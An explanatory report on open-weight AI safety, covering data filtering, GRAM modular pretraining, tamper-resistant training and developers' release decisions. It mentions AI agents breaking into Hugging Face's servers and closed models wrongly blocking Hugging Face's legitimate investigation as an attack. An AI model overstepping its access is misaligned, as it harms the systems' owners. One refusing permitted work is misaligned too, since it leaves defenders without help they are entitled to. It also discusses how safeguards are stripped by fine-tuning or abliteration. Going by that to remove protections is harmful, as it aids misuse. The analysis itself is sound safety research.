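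Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the big companies could certainly do this kind of filtering. "Who knows if they do it," she added. Companies keep their pretraining methods secret from competitors, and describing their data in detail could expose them to copyright claims, so filtering may be more common than the published record suggests.

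OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines did not rely on filtering training data to justify their releases. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss mainly with its tests of a maliciously fine-tuned copy, which would have been necessary even if the filter had worked perfectly. Meta and Thinking Machines based their arguments on how capable their models were.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

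Filtering dangerous material out of training data removes the knowledge for every user of the model. A company that sells a virology assistant to vetted laboratories and also wants to publish an open-weight model would have to train two models or give up one of the two products. Researchers have therefore tried to train a single model that stores dangerous knowledge in parts the developer can delete.

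The idea comes from *Gradient Routing*, a method Alex Cloud and others proposed in 2024. During training, a signal called the gradient determines how each weight changes after each piece of text. Normally, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing blocks the signal in chosen parts of the network, so the developer decides which text can change which weights.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, which reserved a few of the model's neurons and attention heads (the parts that relate one word to another) for a dangerous subject. Text labelled as dangerous could change only the reserved part, and the model had to predict text labelled as safe with that part switched off. Text with an uncertain label could change the whole model. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

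The test used a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. After the removal, the model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model. A model that had unlearned biology after training, by the RMU method, needed only 13 million. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 million with a narrow filter and 92 million with a broader one. The tested method slowed training on other subjects by 6%.

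### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the team members work at AE Studio, a technology company, and they collaborated with researchers at Anthropic.

Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of neurons that processes every token. GRAM adds several small blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of whichever blocks are on:

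> h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

- h_in and h_out are the numbers that enter and leave this part of the layer.
- E₁ is the large general block, or core, and E₂ to E_N are the small modules.
- Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on, and the virology module always learns. When it trains on general text, the core learns, and in some batches a randomly chosen module is on and learns too. Turning on random modules keeps the core's performance from depending on which modules are present. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology. To publish a safer open-weight model, the developer would have to delete the module from the files, because users could turn a disabled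 module back on.

The separation is not complete. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in the paper's main experiments they were frozen for only about half of that text and updated on the rest. This was a deliberate compromise, because in tests on a small model, training the general weights on all the sensitive text made the model better at the subjects it was supposed to keep but left more of the sensitive knowledge in place after deletion.

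### What the experiments found

Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge by how well it predicts text, and express the result as a compute ratio. If a model with its virology module deleted predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model trained on everything does 60% of the way through its training, its compute ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be 0 on a deleted subject and at least 1 on everything else.

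The simplest experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories sorted by topic. The researchers treated four topics, such as alien encounters, as stand-ins for dangerous material. In the table, MaxEnt is a method of unlearning after training. "Detachable adapters" means training the model on filtered data, then training a small set of added weights on the sensitive topics. The developer can leave those weights out.

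| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Detachable adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost exactly matched filtering, while the model that had unlearned the topics recovered nearly all its knowledge of them. But even a model that had never seen a story about aliens scored 0.78, because predicting such a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. The measure is useful for comparing methods, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

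A more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. It had modules for virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, with 40 million tokens for each. GRAM again did about as well as filtering, both before and after an attacker retrained the model on the deleted subject. Fine-tuning again undid most of the unlearning. The developer can keep or delete each of the four modules separately, so one training run produces 16 possible models.

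Detachable adapters did about as well as GRAM here, and they would be simpler for a developer whose only concern is the open release. The developer would train on filtered data, publish the resulting model and keep the adapters private. GRAM had a clearer advantage when the labels were incomplete. In a 400-million-parameter version of the experiment, the researchers hid half of the labels. Filtering then let much of the sensitive text through as ordinary data, and the ratio on removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text too.

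This could matter a great deal in practice, because no developer can label trillions of tokens correctly. But the researchers hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it might repeatedly miss dangerous details in long documents about something else. Roland and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

The method is also untested on a finished chat model. Roland and colleagues don't know whether refusal training and the other stages after pretraining would preserve the separation or weaken it. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will, but it mentioned the work in a statement on open-weight models as one of the methods that might make such models safer.

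### Does filtering keep working in larger models?

The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest GRAM model had 5 billion. Inkling and Muse Spark Open are more than 100 times larger than either.

Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained without the virology text fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, and recovered less when retrained. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports that removing individual tokens, while keeping the rest of the document, can shape a model's abilities cheaply at scale, even with imperfect labels.

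But comparing a filtered model with an ordinary one of the same size makes filtering look especially effective. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the bigger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish needs to know what it can do, not just that it would have been more dangerous without filtering.

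The retraining result also partly reflects how the researchers set up the attack. They gave the attacker about half a million tokens at every model size, while the amount of virology text in training grew with the model. By the published proportions, the attacker had the equivalent of about 22% of the original virology text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, so it is unsurprising that the largest model resisted retraining better.

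The studies tested retraining so differently that their results are hard to compare.

| Study | Parameters | Text used to restore the knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | About 300 million tokens | Still well below the unfiltered model |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens | Filtered models caught up with the ordinary one |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | Partial recovery, less in larger models |
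| Chen and colleagues | Not reported | None | Not tested |
| Wallace and colleagues | 117 billion | None of the removed text | Not tested |

Filtering beat unlearning wherever researchers retrained both kinds of model, and no training-based defence has as consistent a record. But Shilov and colleagues' filtered models eventually caught up, so filtering only increases the data and computing an attacker needs. Nobody has measured that increase for a model people would want to misuse.

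Larger models may also be better at inferring what the filter removed. Readers of O'Brien's post objected that a model that understands physics and chemistry well could reconstruct the missing material, particularly since traces of it survive in news stories, fiction and general textbooks. The *Deep Ignorance* models were too weak to test this. The objection seems stronger for facts that follow from general principles than for the practical details of handling a particular pathogen, which people mostly learned by trial and error.

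### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A developer can remove most virology from a model and still have a useful general assistant. Hacking is different because it draws on the skills that make a model good at programming. A model has to understand what the code does, notice where it could go wrong and test the idea, whether it is looking for a flaw to exploit or fixing one.

O'Brien wants to know whether developers can filter out offensive hacking knowledge without weakening a model's ordinary software engineering. He calls this "plausibly difficult", though he had expected the same of biology. Coding is also one of the main things customers pay for, so developers can tolerate much less damage to it than to virology.

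Roland and colleagues trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on academic papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and tested how well the model could predict more such papers. Nearly all of the programming code stayed in the core, so the test doesn't show whether deleting the module removes practical skill. The model might lose its knowledge of the academic literature but still be able to find a bug. The Lisp module is closer to a test of practical skill, and it showed that a developer can separate one programming language from the others. But attackers and defenders work in the same languages, so separating languages doesn't separate offensive skills from defensive ones.

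Removing documents about hacking wouldn't have made much difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss either, because the model's failures at hacking exercises had little to do with missing knowledge. GLM-5.3 got some of its hacking skill from practice during training, which a filter on pretraining text can't prevent. A developer who wants to limit hacking skill in an open-weight model would also have to decide how much of this practice to give it.

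## Why did developers measure tampering risk instead of training resistance in?

OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines published open-weight models without claiming that the weights would resist tampering. OpenAI and Thinking Machines altered copies of their models, measured how dangerous the copies were, and released the weights when the results looked acceptable. They explained those tests in some detail but said much less about why they left out tamper-resistant training.

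Other developers have said just as little. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten open language models from 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten developers. Six reports described some selection of training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training. The ten models included Google's Gemma 3 but none from Meta. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers aren't using tamper-resistant training, are using it without saying so, or are waiting for methods that work.

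Secret use of tamper-resistant training seems the least likely of these. A developer whose model was hard to tamper with would want to advertise that, and outsiders would probably notice. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, as saying that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A developer may still have tried tamper-resistant training privately and given up on it.

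### What the developers have said

OpenAI has discussed tamper resistance mainly as something for the future. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold, and that safe releases will then probably need new methods, such as TAR and self-destructing models. They also call for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. They don't say whether OpenAI tried any of these training methods on gpt-oss.

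Thinking Machines has come closer to giving a reason. It describes selecting training data or training a model further to reduce its dangerous abilities as "an active research question rather than an established solution". *Announcing Safety Research Grants* also lists tamper-resistant training among the problems the company wants outsiders to work on. Thinking Machines evidently considers the methods unready, though it doesn't say whether it tried any on Inkling.

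Meta and Google have explained less. Google said that abliteration affects all open models but didn't say why it chose its particular safeguards. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open weights, but didn't say whether that training was meant to survive modification. Both companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

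Most of the possible explanations therefore rest on inference.

| Possible reason | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|
| The methods are unreliable | Partly stated by Thinking Machines; inferred for the others |
| They cost too much ability or computing power | Inferred |
| They obstruct customisation | Inferred |
| Release policies depend on how dangerous a model is | Inferred from the policies |
| The release adds little risk | Stated by OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines as a reason to release, but not as a reason to leave out resistance |
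| No customer, competitor or law required more | Inferred |

### Unreliable methods

There is good evidence that developers measured tampering risk partly because the methods for training resistance in were unreliable. Outside testers had broken two of these defences, TAR and RepNoise, months before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had reason to doubt such defences, and they cite two of the papers that reported weaknesses in them.

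Casper said in a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that progress on defences added after pretraining had been extremely limited. His pessimism is more credible because he works on these defences himself.

But unreliability can't be the whole explanation, because developers use refusal training even though it is also easy to remove. Refusal training is still useful when nobody tampers with the model, since it affects what ordinary users see. Tamper resistance that fails against tampering offers little beyond some protection against accidental damage.

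An unreliable defence could also do harm if a developer trusted it and released a model that would otherwise have stayed private. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tampering tests, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever tests they choose.

The methods might improve if large developers worked on them. Casper and colleagues suggest running the training for longer, starting it during pretraining, or simulating a wider range of attacks. The poor results so far come from small models and don't show what a company with a large computing budget could achieve. But Casper and colleagues accept that training after pretraining may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

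### The cost in ability and computing power

TAR damaged the model's general ability and fluency. Casper and colleagues report that defences able to withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to do this. Few customers would accept a noticeably worse model to protect other people from its misuse.

Computing power is a weaker explanation, because the amount needed probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI by itself. Suppose TAR's training kept its eight processors busy for a full week (an invented figure), or 1,344 processor-hours. Gpt-oss-120b is about fifteen times larger than TAR's test model, so if the time grew in proportion to size, it would need about 20,000 processor-hours. That is about 1% of the 2.1 million OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. Memory limits and failed attempts could raise the total several times over, and someone would also have to make the method work on a very different kind of model.

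Cost explains even less in the case of pretraining-data filtering, which was inexpensive in *Deep Ignorance* and left general ability intact. Timing may matter more. A developer has to filter before pretraining, and Casper and colleagues point out that it may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run and could then have to start again. A developer can test a tampered copy shortly before release, without changing the product, and publish on schedule if the result is good.

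### Customisation

Developers release open weights partly so that people can change them. Thinking Machines argues that people know best what AI should do in their own work and should be able to shape their models directly. The signatories of the July letter likewise want organisations to be able to adapt models to their own needs. Training models to resist change could make this harder.

For example, *Our research agenda* from Base Labs, a research lab set up by the AI hosting company Baseten, proposes retraining other developers' open models to remove censorship and give them different values. If the original developer had made those behaviours hard to change, Base Labs would face the same obstacle as a criminal trying to remove a model's refusals.

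Safeguards can also obstruct people who are defending themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its investigation. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. If those models had been built with a lasting refusal to help with hacking, they might have blocked the investigators too.

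However, customisation is a plausible reason to avoid tamper-resistant refusals but a poor reason to avoid filtering, because narrow gaps in knowledge restrict it much less. TAR's biosecurity model could still learn economics, and filtering doesn't interfere with fine-tuning on harmless subjects. Most companies could customise a model that knew little virology without noticing the gap. Vaccine companies would notice, but they are a small part of the market, and the AI developer could offer them a hosted model with the knowledge left in.

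### Release policies and outside pressure

OpenAI's policy made measuring tampering risk the natural choice, because its main safeguard requirements begin at the High threshold. OpenAI's advisers concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned copy was below High, so OpenAI had little reason under the policy to add another safeguard.

But such policies also leave room for tamper resistance. Meta allows safeguards to lower a model's rating from high to moderate, and OpenAI considers the available safeguards in its decisions. A developer whose model was too dangerous to publish could in principle train it to resist tampering and try again. It would still have to attack the resistant model to show that the training worked before it could responsibly rely on that resistance.

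Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. The developer pays for the research and accepts any loss of ability in the model, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise become victims. Base Labs says many organisations hesitate to use open models because they don't trust them, and gives hidden trigger words as one example of the risks. A company running a model may pay to remove trigger words because they threaten the company itself, whereas tamper resistance restricts that company in order to protect everyone else.

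OpenAI and Thinking Machines don't mention any law that required them to build in resistance to tampering. In July 2026 Anthropic was still campaigning for mandatory testing, a smaller demand than mandatory resistance. But OpenAI ran its malicious fine-tuning study without a legal requirement, so the lack of one can't fully explain why it did no more. Developers also have a growing interest in avoiding a political backlash. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that lawmakers were noticing how easily people could remove refusals.

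### The marginal-risk argument

Developers have defended their open releases mainly by arguing that the models added little to what people could already do. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a new one inconveniences legitimate users and barely hinders criminals. Making the new model tamper-resistant also seems pointless, since anyone who found it too hard to alter could use the old one.

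The comparison has to cover more than test scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores, although models may also differ in how often they make things up and how easily people can run or fine-tune them. If two models know the same amount about pathogens but one runs on a laptop and the other needs a data centre, publishing the laptop version adds risk even though its score is no higher. Thinking Machines likewise says that showing a model isn't more dangerous than existing ones is "important but not sufficient".

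OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight because it could do so little after release. That reasoning is also questionable, since a developer that can't undo a mistake has more reason to set a strict limit on absolute risk too.

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that a series of releases could gradually make open models dangerous even if no single release made a large difference.

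Suppose, using invented numbers, that models are scored for danger and one that scores 100 or more should not be public. The best open model scores 72. Ten developers then release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer follows a rule that allows it to publish a model scoring no more than five points above the best one already available.

| Release | Score | Above the previous best | Above the original 72 |
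|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 78 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 87 | 3 | 15 |
| 9 | 99 | 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 102 | 3 | 30 |

Although every developer obeys the rule, together they cross the limit. If each test has a margin of error of four points, no developer can be sure that its own model is an advance. The tenth developer can truthfully say that if it withheld its model, people would still have one that scored 99.

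A rule based on absolute risk would stop the tenth release, or an earlier one if attackers could get more out of a model than the developer did. If a skilled attacker could add another eight points, the sixth model would reach 98 and stay below the limit, but the seventh would rise from 93 to 101 and exceed it. The developer therefore has to know roughly where the limit is and how much its own test underestimates what attackers can do, and neither is easy to establish.

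Real developers use a similar moving baseline. Gpt-oss was better at finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures than the open models OpenAI compared it with, and its release made that ability available to everyone. Each more capable release raises the baseline, so the least cautious developer can make everyone else's next release look harmless.

Gradual releases have the advantage of giving society time to improve its defences between them. A model scoring 102 may do less damage after two years of preparation than at the start. This is more reassuring for hacking, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, than for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Progress is also less smooth than it looks on an invented scale with equal steps. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was well ahead of other open models at hacking.

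### When a test shows danger

Testing a tampered copy measures a danger but doesn't reduce it. If OpenAI had found that its fine-tuned gpt-oss was above the High capability threshold, it would have needed to change the weights or withhold them.

It could have kept the model private, as Meta did with the first versions of Muse Spark. Thinking Machines says a model held back today may become safe enough to release later, as defences improve. Withholding works only while the weights stay secure, and it denies legitimate users the privacy and control that an open-weight model gives.

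Staged access is a compromise. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with a limited group using a hosted model, moves to monitored public access, and may end with open weights. Security teams can find and fix flaws before criminals can get the weights. Vetted safety researchers can study the model's internals, the kind of research that showed how easy refusals are to remove.

Staging reduces the danger only if the developer is prepared to stop before the last stage. If it publishes the weights on a fixed date regardless of what it learns, the delay gives defenders some warning, but attackers still get the same model. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 had this limitation. Thinking Machines says its stages don't automatically lead to open weights, but it hasn't yet published the conditions that would make it stop. It also warns that the stages have to move fast enough for the lessons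 to remain useful, which could pressure a developer to continue before it has good evidence.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model while the developer keeps the weights, so the developer can monitor what customers do and cut off their access. Thinking Machines, which sells this service through Tinker, claims that hosted fine-tuning keeps most of the benefits of openness, but that depends on the customer. A company that wants a model to write in its own style may lose very little, while a hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere loses the main advantage of an open-weight model. Hosted fine-tuning also gives attackers more ways to misuse a model than prompts do, and Casper and colleagues note that developers still can't reliably detect people who disguise harmful training data.

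They also discuss ways to give people part of a model. A developer could publish some layers and run the rest on its own servers. Users would have to exchange data with the server for each piece of text, which would slow the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's cooperation is further from practical use, since existing systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

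A developer could also publish a smaller, weaker model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. But a smaller model isn't much weaker at some tasks, as Glimmer's scores on textbook biology showed, so the developer would have to tamper with it and test it too.

Ideally, the developer would remove the dangerous knowledge and keep everything else. AE Studio (2026) promotes GRAM, the modular training method it developed with Anthropic, as an alternative to releasing everything or nothing. In the experiments, retraining partly restored the removed knowledge, so the press release overstates the result when it claims that the knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. A developer would also have to use GRAM from the start of training. If it trained a model without GRAM and discovered the danger just before release, there would be no separate module to delete.

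### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

These choices became a political issue in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its options included sanctions on Chinese labs accused of stealing American research through distillation.

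On 24 July, American technology companies published the open letter opposing such restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that it had 25 signatories when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it. PPC Land counted 77 organisations three days later, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which worked on *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic and Thinking Machines do not appear on the list.

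The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control after release. They oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that dependence on a few companies creates its own dangers. In their view, publishing the weights lets many more people find flaws and develop safeguards. They want rigorous testing and protections aimed at demonstrated harms.

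Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in supports the argument about defenders. Outsiders found the flaws in the tamper-resistance methods TAR and RepNoise by working on published weights, which supports the argument about scrutiny. But the developer of an open-weight model can't fix a flaw for everyone, as the developer of a closed model can, because the flawed copies stay in circulation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a company statement. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He also argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries more about an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights.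 To prevent that, he wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry a greater risk of misuse than closed ones because it is hard to add safeguards or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He doubts the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

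Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective, and he thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. He doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails.

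Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open models are cheaper competitors. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Both sides oppose a ban and want testing, so their positions are closer than the argument suggested. They mainly disagree over who has to produce the evidence. Amodei wants developers to test for danger before publication, while the signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and respond to demonstrated harms.

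Thinking Machines takes a position between Anthropic and the signatories. It calls safe open-weight models public goods and aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, but it rejects indiscriminate release. It is unsure whether powerful open models would help attackers or defenders more. None of the three proposes requiring developers to train models to resist tampering.

### Funding for safeguards that last

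After releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines offered researchers grants of up to $50,000, in credits for its Tinker service, for work on the safety of open-weight models. On tamper resistance, it wants training that survives both deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning, and it suggests judging a defence by attacks its designers didn't train against. It would also welcome proof that some kinds of lasting protection are impossible.

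The company also wants better ways to find hazardous training data, and a way to measure how a model's risk rises with the attacker's time, data and effort. Such a measure would help address the weakness in OpenAI's study, which estimated the danger from one kind of well-funded attacker but not from one with less money.

These grants are small compared with what OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend, which was at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, or twenty times the largest grant. A fine-tuning service is also better suited to testing defences added after pretraining than to training new models on filtered data, although filtering has the better record.

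TecnoAndroid reports that Base Labs is working with Hugging Face and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, to develop and publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring safe open-weight models. Smaller developers could then use the methods without paying for the research. Base Labs has also promised safety tools for open models, mainly to persuade hesitant organisations to use the models. Those organisations need protection from hidden behaviour in the models they download, so the tools could succeed commercially even if they don't make it harder to remove a model's refusals.
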